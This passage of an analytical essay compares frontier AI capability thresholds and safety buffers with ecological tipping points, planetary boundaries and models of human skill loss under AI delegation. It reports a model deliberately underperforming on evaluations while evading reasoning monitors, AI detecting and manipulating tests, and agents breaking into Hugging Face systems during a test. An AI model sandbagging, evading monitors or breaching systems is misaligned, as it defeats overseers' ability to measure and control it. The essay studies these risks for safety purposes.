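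The problem also arises outside biology. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy change log that it judged Claude Opus 4.6 not to have crossed the AI-research threshold then in force. It added that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

This experience fits the view that thresholds are lines people draw. When the harvested population in the first section passes its fold, it falls from about 4.8 to about 0.4, so it is easy to tell which side it is on without a long trial. The phrase "significantly help" is vague, as "tall" is. With a vague threshold and rising capability, we would expect each new model to pass a few more tests, with no obvious moment of change.

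The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because much of the ambiguity comes from the tests. They measure what a model knows, whereas the threshold concerns what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help. Imprecise tests of knowledge could make a sharp change in that practical ability hard to see. In the capability equation from the previous section, growth stayed gentle for some time after the fold, so a system could also have tipped and still look ordinary. Anthropic's experience counts against a sudden, dramatic change at the threshold, but it is little help in ruling out a fold whose effects take time to appear.

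The zone of ambiguity is also a problem for the view that a threshold is a mark on a rising curve. Developers have curves of test scores, but the definitions refer to how much a model helps a novice. Developers have no curve for that, and infer it from the scores, from experts and from a few slow trials. So people do choose the thresholds, but they know little about the curve on which they place them.

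Ambiguity about whether a threshold has been crossed can also benefit a company. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's own reasons for the rewrite was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, since crossing one would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. In the biological case, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, while it was still uncertain whether they were required. But such an incentive makes sense only if crossing a threshold is partly a matter of declaration, unlike a lake turning murky, which happens whether or not its managers announce it.

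OpenAI reached a clearer verdict on computer security. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of testing, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. A model is Critical in this area if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

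That took 25 days, far less than a laboratory trial, largely because an attack on software either works or fails. Experts had Astra attack a well-protected web browser, and it built a chain of attacks that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

Even so, one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI combined these results with automated tests and judged that together they met the definition. Its framework allows this because test scores inform the decision and an internal group weighs all the evidence. The zone of ambiguity was narrower here, but the decision still required judgement.

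### Warning by distance

If a threshold is a line that people have drawn, developers only need to know where the line is, how far below it a model is and how fast models are improving to have warning. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's original plan to run early warning evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level.

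Google now assesses a new leading model against its critical levels before first releasing it outside the company, and assesses later versions if they are substantially more capable. It also sets alert thresholds somewhat below the critical levels as a safety buffer, because a model that reaches an alert threshold might be followed by one that reaches the critical level before the next assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means stronger safeguards. If Google decides the critical level is still a long way off, it may simply raise the alert threshold.

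OpenAI's version has automated tests with pass marks, which it calls "indicative thresholds", and slower studies with human experts that check whether the automated tests can be trusted. Critical slowing down can in principle show that a tipping point is near even when nobody knows where it lies. OpenAI's tests work without a restoring force, but they require a known line.

How big should the buffer be? Suppose that some measured ability doubles every four months and that developers test their models every three. Between tests it grows by a factor of

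2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68

In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold, nobody reacts, and progress continues for another three months. If the capability threshold is 100, the alert must be no higher than 100/1.68, or about 59. An alert at 70 would be too high, because a model could score 69 on one test and its successor 116 on the next.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Growth between tests | Highest safe alert |
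|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 1.68-fold | 59 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2.83-fold | 35 |
| 2 months | 3 months | 2.83-fold | 35 |
| 2 months | 6 months | 8-fold | 12 |

These figures include no time to react. If stronger safeguards take two months to build, the buffer has to cover five months of growth, a factor of 2.38, and the alert threshold drops to 42. Google describes alert thresholds as only marginally earlier than critical levels, which would be true only if progress between assessments were much slower than in this example. The calculation also needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as the length of tasks a model can complete, rather than a percentage score on an exam, which cannot double from 60%.

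Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in scale between a model and the next threshold. In October 2024 the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish whether a model had this buffer, and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. The new policy replaced the fixed number with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect results.

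The buffer was measured in model scale and the threshold in ability, so the developer has to know how ability depends on scale to convert one into the other. A sixfold increase in scale would multiply ability by about 2.4 if ability rose with the square root of scale, and by six if it rose in direct proportion. Near a fold, no fixed factor would be safe. In the simplest version of the capability equation in the previous section, raising the forcing by about 4%, from 0.24 to 0.25, reaches the fold.

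Anthropic considered the missing buffer a minimal risk at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and added that it might need numerical predictions later. A safety buffer therefore works only if there is no fold between today's model and the threshold. If there is one, the statistical warning signals from ecology would be useful, provided that AI development meets the conditions for them.

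### How the warning can fail

Even without a fold, the method depends on tests that show what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw ability out of existing models. The buffer must also cover the gap between measured and actual ability. If a test brings out only two-thirds of a model's ability, the alert in the first row of the table must fall from 59 to about 40. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out even basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

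More troublingly, a model might perform badly on purpose. OpenAI tried to provoke this in Astra, released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection. It was also less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. In most of these cases, OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid its monitors, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The result shows that Astra can hide its capabilities when pushed to, but not that it does so unprompted.

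A model would also have to detect when it was being tested. Anthropic's July 2026 policy says the company cannot guarantee that it will always be able to make the case for safety, partly because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Google tracks part of this problem as a separate threshold, for models that can work out details of their situation and get around basic oversight. Testing for that level is difficult because a model that had reached it might be able to spoil the test. Repeating the test would not average out this error as it does ordinary measurement errors. The error also grows with ability, so a buffer based on the errors of earlier models would probably be too small.

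Tests can also overstate ability or become too easy to measure further progress. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. A perfect score also cannot rise, so a test that every new model passes no longer measures how far away the line is. Anthropic's quick biology tests have nearly reached that point. Harder tests help, but they can take a long time, as the wet-lab trial shows.

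The remaining danger is that progress speeds up between tests. If the developer who tests every three months has set the alert at 59, and the doubling time falls from four months to two just after a test, a model line that was at the alert reaches the threshold in a month and a half. By the next test it is at 168 and has been over the threshold for six weeks. Google's answer is to test more often or adjust the alerts if progress makes the buffer inadequate, but it can do so only after it notices the change.

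OpenAI's experience with Astra is the closest thing to a real example in 2026. In February, the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and by early August it could not rule out Critical. It had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any model reached a Critical level. On 18 August, the update was still to come, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

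Two levels reached about six months apart do not demonstrate that the capabilities of leading models were "rapidly accelerating", as OpenAI wrote. They give only one interval, and a steady trend with a large step between one model and the next would look the same. The warning did, however, arrive late. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development, but when OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, it was still pausing Astra work that did not meet its stricter security controls. It later delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

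Serious incidents can also involve models below a threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. The break-in depended on the test conditions as well as the models' ability, and a safety buffer accounts only for ability.

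## Planetary boundaries: a precedent from Earth science

Earth scientists have argued over whether limits set for safety are also tipping points. In 2009, 29 researchers proposed nine "planetary boundaries", limits on human pressure on the planet. The researchers included Marten Scheffer, the lake ecologist responsible for much of the work on early-warning signals. Within a few years, other ecologists accused the group of assuming a global tipping point without evidence, and the group denied it.

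### Choosing a boundary

In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) took as their reference point the Holocene, the roughly 10,000 years of fairly stable conditions in which people developed farming and complex societies. They wanted to know how far people could push the planet before it left that state.

Rockström and colleagues define a threshold as a feature of the Earth itself, a point on some control variable (their name for a control parameter) where a system changes abruptly. A boundary is a value of the same variable that people choose. Where scientists suspect a global threshold, they set the boundary a "safe" distance short of it. Where they know of none, they set it a safe distance from a "dangerous level". How much distance is safe depends on how much risk people will accept, which Rockström and colleagues call a normative judgement.

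For each process, the researchers estimated a zone of uncertainty, the range in which the threshold or dangerous level probably lies, and put the boundary at the safer end. They also assumed, for each boundary, that people had not crossed any of the others. The researchers set numerical boundaries for seven of the nine processes and judged that people had already crossed three, those for climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle.

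### Carbon dioxide

Climate change is the process most closely tied to suspected tipping points. The group set its boundary at 350 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the air, and set a second limit on the planet's energy imbalance. The carbon dioxide figures come mainly from the history of the polar ice sheets. Evidence from the past 65 million years suggests that the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to 450 ppm, give or take 100. That gives a zone of uncertainty from 350 to 550 ppm, and the boundary is its lower end. In 2009 the air held about 387 ppm.

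This evidence comes from a cooling planet, but today's ice sheets are on a warming one. If ice has hysteresis, it forms and melts at different CO2 concentrations. An ice sheet reflects sunlight and its high surface stays cold, so it could survive at a concentration where a new one would not form. The threshold for melting would then be above 450 ppm, so the boundary would be more cautious than it looks. Rockström and colleagues mention the uncertainty about hysteresis but do not adjust for it. They also count at least nine parts of the climate system that might tip, including the Indian monsoon, each with its own sensitivity to warming. Atmospheric CO2 passed 350 ppm in the late 1980s without any sudden collapse of an ice sheet, but this is not evidence against the boundary, which marks where the group thought the risk began to rise.

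Steffen, Richardson and colleagues (2015), in *Planetary boundaries*, kept the boundary at 350 ppm but lowered the top of the zone to 450, which makes the same concentration look more alarming. The 423 ppm that Down To Earth reported in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* (2025) is a little over a third of the way through the original zone but nearly three-quarters of the way through the revised one.

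### Land and species

For land use, the group thought a global threshold unlikely but expected regional ones, such as a point at which clearing a little more of the Amazon would turn the rest into savannah. It still set a boundary at 15% of the world's ice-free land under crops, with a zone of uncertainty up to 20%. Farmers were using about 12%, and the group expected people to convert the remaining 3%, roughly 400 million hectares, over the coming decades. Rockström and colleagues argue for a limit because farmland stores less carbon and supports fewer species, but they do not derive the 15% figure in their discussion of land.

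Six years later, the 2015 revision put land use over its boundary. It replaced the cropland measure with one based on forest, requiring at least 75% of the original forest area to remain, and only about 62% did. Cropland was still decades away from its 15% boundary, so the new verdict must have come mainly from the change of measure. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) kept the forest measure.

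| Revision | Carbon dioxide: boundary and top of zone | Level then | Land use: boundary | Level then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 350 and 550 ppm | 387 ppm | At most 15% of land under crops | About 12% |
| 2015 | 350 and 450 ppm | 399 ppm | At least 75% of original forest left | 62% |
| 2023 | 350 and 450 ppm | 417 ppm | At least 75% of original forest left | 60% |

The measure for biodiversity has changed more often. In 2009 the boundary was 10 extinctions a year for every million species, with a zone of uncertainty up to 100. Fossils suggest a natural rate of 0.1 to 1, and the group put the current rate at 100 or more. If there are 8 million species, the boundary is 80 extinctions a year and the estimated current number is at least 800. The group called the extinction rate an interim indicator because nobody could yet measure how biodiversity helps to regulate the planet.

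Future Earth's *A planetary boundary for biodiversity* (2015) recounts how a 2012 workshop led to a paper on the weaknesses of the extinction rate as a measure. The 2015 revision renamed the boundary "biosphere integrity" and added an intactness index, which compares the abundance of many species with that in undisturbed habitat. The index's boundary was 90%, with a zone of uncertainty down to 30%. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* judges a range that wide to be of limited use for policy. In 2023 Richardson and colleagues replaced the index with the share of plant growth that people take or prevent. They put the limit at 10% and the current figure at about 30%.

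The number of crossed boundaries rose from three in 2009 to four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025, when ocean acidification joined the list. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), a companion to the yearly assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, still lists seven. Part of this rise is real, as the carbon dioxide figures show, and part comes from new measures and from boundaries that had not yet been quantified in 2009.

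### Does the living world have a tipping point?

Brook, Ellis and colleagues (2013), in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?*, asked what it would take for life on land to tip as a whole. Their definition of a tipping point is broader than a fold bifurcation because it includes steep changes without hysteresis. They conclude that a planetary shift needs either strong connections between continents, or similar pressures on ecosystems everywhere and similar responses to those pressures.

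Suppose, for example, that a thousand lakes each have a fold, and that the phosphorus levels at which they turn murky are spaced evenly between 0.05 and 0.25 milligrams per litre. If phosphorus rises in all of them together, each increase of 0.01 turns another 50 lakes murky, and the number of murky lakes rises in a straight line. It would jump only if the lakes shared a threshold, or if each murky lake helped to tip its neighbours.

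Brook and colleagues find that the real world is more like the thousand different lakes. Some models have the Amazon shifting to savannah at 3 to 4°C of warming, but regions differ in how much they warm and how they respond. Populations in broken-up habitat can collapse when 10 to 30% of the original habitat is left, but the exact point depends on the species and the surrounding land. Distant ecosystems sometimes affect each other. For example, snow geese that feed on farmland in the western United States have multiplied and damaged the Arctic land they migrate to. Brook and colleagues think such links are too few and too weak to tip the whole biosphere.

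Brook and colleagues' argument is about life on land, which leaves the oceans, ice and atmosphere as possible routes to a global shift. In *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points*, Lenton and Williams (2013) trace the rare global tipping points of the past to the planet's large coupled systems, not to local ecosystems. Hughes, Carpenter, Rockström, Scheffer and colleagues (2013) replied to Brook and colleagues in *Multiscale regime shifts and planetary boundaries*. They see no reason why the abrupt planetary changes of the past should not happen again, but they deny that the boundaries framework ever assumed a tipping point for the biosphere.

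Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, criticize the biodiversity boundary more sharply. They treat planetary boundaries as a theory of tipping points and ask how an extinction rate could cause one. Polynesian settlers in Hawaii wiped out so many species that the global extinction rate would have been exceptional even when averaged over a decade, but it is unclear why that would make ecosystems collapse elsewhere. Montoya and colleagues argue that neither theory nor data support a level of biodiversity below which ecosystems stop working properly. They also see a moral hazard, because a "safe operating space" encourages people to keep depleting nature inside it. And if people cross a supposedly catastrophic line and notice nothing, they may stop trusting scientists.

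Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied through the Stockholm Resilience Centre in *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017). They quoted their 2015 revision, which says a planetary boundary "is not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point". They assume that most of the nine processes have no global threshold, and where there is evidence of one, they do not set the boundary there. On moral hazard, they pointed out that their critics praise an international target to protect 17% of land and 10% of the ocean, which people could just as easily treat as permission to stop there.

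Rockström's group is right about the definition, which is in the 2009 paper. But the misreading is easy to understand, because the paper's abstract explains the danger of crossing boundaries by "the risk of crossing thresholds" without limiting this to the processes that have them. The reply also answers only half of the criticism. If no threshold lies behind the biodiversity boundary, the number 10 needs some other justification, and the only one in the 2009 paper is that it is within a factor of ten of the natural rate.

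Elsewhere, the group compared a tipping point to a cliff and a boundary to a fence near it. Montoya and colleagues quote this comparison in a second letter, *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, and find it entertaining but unhelpful. It works well for carbon dioxide but not for biodiversity, where nobody has found a tipping point.

In *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026) looked for signs of collapse in 1,623 series of African wildlife counts. In series with at least seven counts, populations were on average growing or close to stable. Of the 14 species with the most data, only the black rhino was mostly declining. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse of large African mammals, but much weaker evidence about insects, plants or soils. Rockström's group also says it never proposed the tipping point that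 the paper tests.

### Looking for thresholds in 4,601 results

Montoya and Donohue also took part in a much larger search. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. These contained 4,601 comparisons between an ecosystem under some pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or the loss of predators, and a similar one without it. Within each meta-analysis, Hillebrand and colleagues ordered the comparisons from the weakest pressure to the strongest and ran three tests.

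| What the test looked for | Meta-analyses that showed it |
|---|---|
| Responses that change as pressure increases | 23 of 36 |
| A change in how widely responses vary | 8 of 36 |
| Responses that fall into separate groups | 0 of 36 |

Responses should vary more widely around a threshold, because some ecosystems will have tipped and others will not. In three of the eight cases, however, the variation grew only at the strongest pressure, and in two it shrank. The remaining three looked like thresholds: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on microbial respiration. This variation is measured across many ecosystems under similar pressure, whereas the variance used as an early-warning signal is measured in one ecosystem over time.

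Hillebrand and colleagues then checked what the tests could detect by running them on simulated data, with 1,000 datasets for each of nine scenarios. Without noise, the tests worked well. With moderate noise, the test for separate groups failed completely, and the test for variation quickly became unreliable unless all ecosystems shared the same threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the score of 0 out of 36 is therefore weak evidence that thresholds are absent. Their practical objection is stronger. If nobody can find the thresholds in thousands of results, managers cannot use them to set limits.

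Lade and colleagues (2021), mostly from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, replied in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces* that pooling data from many ecosystems hides thresholds that differ from case to case. They added that a safe limit need not depend on a threshold. If damage rises gradually with pressure, people can decide how much damage they will accept and set the limit at the corresponding pressure. This is sound in principle, but Hillebrand and colleagues found that some ecosystems changed more than fivefold even under the weakest pressures. A limit based on the average response would protect some ecosystems much better than others.

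### Fences without cliffs, and cliffs without fences

A boundary can be useful without a tipping point, as with the ozone layer. Rockström and colleagues set the limit at a 5% loss of ozone outside the polar regions, where they knew of no clear threshold. In 2009 the group wrote that the treaty phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals seemed to have kept the world within this boundary. By its 2017 account, the world crossed the boundary in the late 1980s and came back after the phase-out. The group calls the Antarctic ozone hole a textbook example of a threshold, but it set the boundary outside the polar regions partly because thinning there would do far more harm.

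The phosphorus boundary lies beyond a suspected threshold. Modelling suggests that a sustained phosphorus inflow to the oceans only 20% above the natural rate may have been enough to cause past episodes in which the deep ocean lost its oxygen. The group set the boundary at ten times the natural rate because the ocean responds over about 10,000 years. In its model, a tenfold inflow lasting 1,000 years raised the share of the ocean without oxygen from 0.14 to 0.22 but did not cause a complete loss. A system that responds slowly enough can therefore spend some time beyond a threshold without tipping.

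Early-warning signals can help to find tipping points, but not planetary boundaries themselves. There is no reason to expect anything to recover more slowly as cropland approaches 15% of the land. Where a boundary is set short of a suspected tipping point, the signals would appear in the ice sheet or the ocean current, not in the carbon dioxide level. So the claim on Globaïa's 2026 page that several key systems show the first warning signs of tipping points needs evidence separate from the count of seven crossed boundaries.

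Most capability thresholds resemble the land-use boundary, while Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is closer to the carbon dioxide one. In both fields, changing the measure can reverse a conclusion, and a limit can be useful anyway. But Earth is one continuing system. This year's ice sheet is last year's with some snow added and some ice lost, and the Holocene is a long record of the planet staying within a narrow range. AI models are separate objects, and a new one does not have to inherit the condition of the one it replaces. Earth scientists can also estimate where tipping points are from times when the planet crossed them, whereas AI developers have no such record. However, developers have the advantage that they can train and compare many models of different sizes, while there is only one Earth to test.

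## The view that society tips, not the model

On a third view, the models may only get better, along whatever curve, while their rising ability acts as the control parameter for the people around them. Hospitals, professions and school systems carry their condition from one year into the next, unlike a line of AI models, and they have restoring forces. People who lose a skill can practise until it returns, and inspectors or voters may correct an organisation that makes mistakes. A capability threshold could therefore lie close to a real tipping point in society even though nothing inside the model tips.

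### Skill and delegation

In *The enrichment paradox*, Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han express this view in two equations. H is people's average skill at some kind of work and D is the share of that work they delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. K, which was habitat size in the harvesting model, is here the AI's capability as a fraction of an expert's.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

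dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

People learn from the work they still do, at a rate set by α, and forget what they hand over, at a rate set by β. A small constant, ε = 0.01, lets them relearn even with no skill left. Delegation grows when AI is better than people. The parameter γ sets how sensitive delegation is to that advantage, and δ is the pressure to do what everyone else does.

For any K below 1 there are two stable states. In the skilled state, people have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the dependent state, they have no skill and delegate everything. Between the two lies a saddle, a resting point that attracts the system along one line and repels it on either side. Starting points on one side of that line lead to the skilled state, and those on the other side lead to dependence. One strength of this view is that its self-reinforcing process is easy to identify.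 Delegation erodes skill, and lower skill makes AI look better.

Near the skilled state, H is almost 1 and D is small, so the second equation shrinks to dD/dt = −γ(1 − K)D. A little extra delegation therefore dies away at the recovery rate

λ = γ(1 − K)

This is critical slowing down, with AI capability as the control parameter. The last two columns below use Park, Kim and Han's baseline settings of α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and γ = δ = 0.5.

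| AI capability K | Recovery rate λ | Time for extra delegation to shrink to 37% | Delegation at the saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5γ | 4 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.1γ | 20 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.01γ | 200 | 0.006 |

The dependent state is stable at every capability level K, even zero, so making the AI worse would not bring the skills back. Removing the AI altogether would. Park and colleagues say in one place that going from no skill to half skill takes about 2,000 units of time, but solving their own skill equation with no delegation (D = 0) gives about 92. This is closer to the recovery time of 78 units that they report elsewhere. It is still about four times as long as full delegation takes to halve a skill.

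People can also strengthen the restoring force. In the paper's simulations at K = 0.9, making people do a fifth of their tasks unaided raises their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31.

### Two states that swap places

Stability in these equations disappears at K = 1, but not through a fold. When K is close to 1, skill has time to adjust to delegation, and the pair of equations reduces to roughly

dD/dt = −γ(1 − K)D + cD²

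where c = δ + γβ/α, or 0.8 at the baseline settings. The resting points are D = 0, which is stable, and D = γ(1 − K)/c, which is the saddle. As K rises, the saddle slides towards zero. At K = 1 the two meet, and then they exchange stability. This is a transcritical bifurcation. Unlike at a fold, D = 0 is still a resting point when K is above 1, but any delegation at all now grows. The recovery rate also falls in a straight line rather than as a square root, so more of the slowing comes early.

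This difference matters less than it seems, since D = 0 remains a resting point only because nobody in the model starts using AI unless someone already does. If curious people add a small constant amount e to D in each unit of time, the resting points exist only while γ²(1 − K)² is larger than 4ce. When these quantities are equal, the resting points merge and vanish, as at any fold. With e = 0.002, they merge at K = 0.84.

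Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, found the same in a richer model. People copy others who do better work, and the control parameter is the benefit of AI-assisted work, on a scale where an expert's unaided work is worth 1. With copying alone, a population of experts becomes unstable when the benefit reaches 1. If people choose at random 2% of the time, the skilled state disappears at a fold when the benefit reaches 0.82, and the population returns to unaided work only when the benefit falls below 0.48.

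The width of the gap between the two tipping points depends on details that nobody has settled. In Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, the population jumps to AI at a benefit of about 0.93 and back at 0.33 if everyone has the average skill. If each person has their own skill level, and skills adapt about as fast as habits change, the two points move to 0.96 and 0.79, because people who still work unaided are then better than average and their example stays worth copying. The second stable state vanishes if AI use leaves enough skill intact, or if AI-assisted work loses enough value as everyone's output becomes alike. The gap also narrows if skilled people get more out of AI, an effect that Lambiotte's main model leaves out.

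Not every model of this kind has a level of capability at which society tips. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyse a single learner who has both a skilled and a dependent state at every level of AI skill between 0 and 1. Better AI never removes the skilled state, but it moves the line between the two so that more starting points lead to dependence, and beginners are most at risk. A population of such learners would probably tip a few at a time, like lakes with different phosphorus thresholds.

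### Where 0.85 comes from

Park, Kim and Han report a critical threshold at about K = 0.85, rather than at K = 1, based on a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, run 50 times for each value of K. Average skill at the end was above 0.80 for K below 0.80, and fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. The threshold is the point where average final skill falls most steeply as K increases. They argue that chance carries individuals over the dividing line before the skilled state becomes unstable, much as noise can push a lake out of its clear state before the fold.

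Chance may explain only part of this. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and already delegate a tenth of their work. With the same baseline settings and no noise, the two equations return that population to full skill at K = 0.74 but lead it into dependence at K = 0.75. At K = 0.85, then, the equations predict dependence even without noise. The simulation's threshold may differ, because it includes AI failures on 5% of steps and a setting for the share of tasks that AI can do, which the printed equations lack. But the supplement to *The enrichment paradox* also shows that the starting point matters, since a population that starts at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 stays near full skill for every K below 1. The 0.85 threshold therefore applies to one starting point, and a more skilled population would have a higher threshold.

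Park, Kim and Han estimate today's value of K by dividing a model's score by an expert's on each of four tests, covering general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, and averaging the results.

| Model | Date | Estimated K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.96 |

A less generous estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result lowers its K to 0.83, just under the threshold, but later models are well over it. Taken at face value, these figures imply that society passed its tipping point by 2024 at the latest and is heading for the near-total loss of skill that the simulation shows at K = 0.95.

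A defender can reply that collapse takes time. The simulation runs for 200 steps of unspecified length, which makes its prediction hard to refute. If a step is a week, most of the collapse should be visible by now, but if it is a month, the prediction has more than a decade to run.

The measure is more likely at fault. Exam scores are a poor guide to whether someone would hand over a whole job, and the paper calls these values upper bounds. GPT-4 already scores 1.00 in medicine. The recovery rate is zero at that score, so no restoring force should have kept doctors from delegating since 2023. Calculators also have a K near 1 for arithmetic, but the paper classes them as safe because their scope is narrow. If so, capability alone is not the control parameter. How much of people's work AI can take over also matters, and a capability threshold based only on what a model can do would miss it.

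### What school scores can support

The main test against data uses PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds. Park, Kim and Han fitted a model with three adjustable parameters to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation and beat a separate straight line for each country on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

However, they fitted only the skill equation. For D they used the share of each country's people who were online, so K and the delegation equation played no part. With D fixed, the skill equation has exactly one resting point, so the half of the model they tested cannot have two stable states. The fitted equation also makes the odd prediction that if 90% of a country stays online, mathematical skill will eventually fall below 1% of its full level. The data can't confirm or rule this out, because the average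 for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell only from 500 to 472 in those two decades. A gentle decline shows how fast skills are fading now but very little about where they will settle, and the pandemic, changed curricula and much else could have caused some of it.

The evidence for forgetting itself is better. Students who practised with unrestricted GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students who had not used it. After 12 weeks of using AI, 19 experienced endoscopists were 21% less likely, in relative terms, to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without it. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 53 studies in which performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. Krakauer grades the evidence for skill decay as strong and the evidence for two stable states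 as only "moderate; indirect". Park and colleagues agree that the evidence supports their decay rates but not yet their threshold.

### Resilience that wears away

A society could lose more than skill. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes one overwhelming event. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken economic, political and military systems until they collapse permanently after a shock they would once have survived.

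Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI has spread convincing fakes and intrusive surveillance, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven attack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust blocks a joint response, and regional conflicts turn into wars.

In the first section's terms, the harms make the cup shallower and the blackout is the kick. This scenario fits early-warning theory better than a sudden takeover by a superintelligence does, because there is a state that weakens for a period before it is lost.

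The account depends on how tightly the parts of the world are connected. Past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that they were far less connected than today's, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Trade and finance link societies much more tightly than the distant ecosystems that Brook and colleagues studied are linked, though these links also bring help after a disaster.

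Kasirzadeh calls for a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do, but does not name a variable to measure and treats early-warning signals as an open question. The suggested ways of setting critical thresholds include historical precedent and expert agreement, so for now the thresholds are closer to human judgments than to tipping points anyone has found. A more specific measure, drawn from early-warning theory, is the time a system takes to return to normal after a modest shock. If banks, hospitals or public trust took longer to recover from each successive cyberattack of a similar size, that would be evidence of fading resilience.

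### Which data could carry a signal

*The enrichment paradox* suggests watching measures of skill for rising variance and slower recovery, but its own equations imply that delegation is the better variable to watch. Near the skilled state, skill recovers from a dip at a rate of about α, whatever K is, and only delegation's recovery rate falls to zero. In a rough calculation that uses the paper's noise levels and ignores the limits at 0 and 1, the variance of delegation rises 3.3-fold between K = 0.5 and K = 0.85, while the variance of skill rises by about 2%. Exam results alone would therefore show almost no change before the supposed threshold.

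| Possible record | What pushes it back | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| PISA scores | Teaching | Seven rounds in 19 years, with different pupils each time |
| Adenomas found without AI | Practice | Chance variation in small samples |
| Pilots' tests without automation | Practice | Skills fade over decades, while AI changes in months |
| Share of work people give to AI | Preference for their own work | Still changing too fast to have a settled level |
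| Planted errors that human reviewers catch | Training and supervision | Someone has to keep planting them for years |

The medical record is probably the most promising for skill, because the same doctors repeat the same task. But if a doctor finds adenomas in a quarter of patients, that rate will vary by about 4 percentage points between batches of 100 patients through luck alone. This variation is independent between batches, so it pushes the lag-1 autocorrelation towards zero and can hide a rise. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) also cautions that a drop in performance just after AI is withdrawn may show only that a useful tool is missing. Testing the same people for some weeks afterwards would help to distinguish a brief adjustment from a lost skill.

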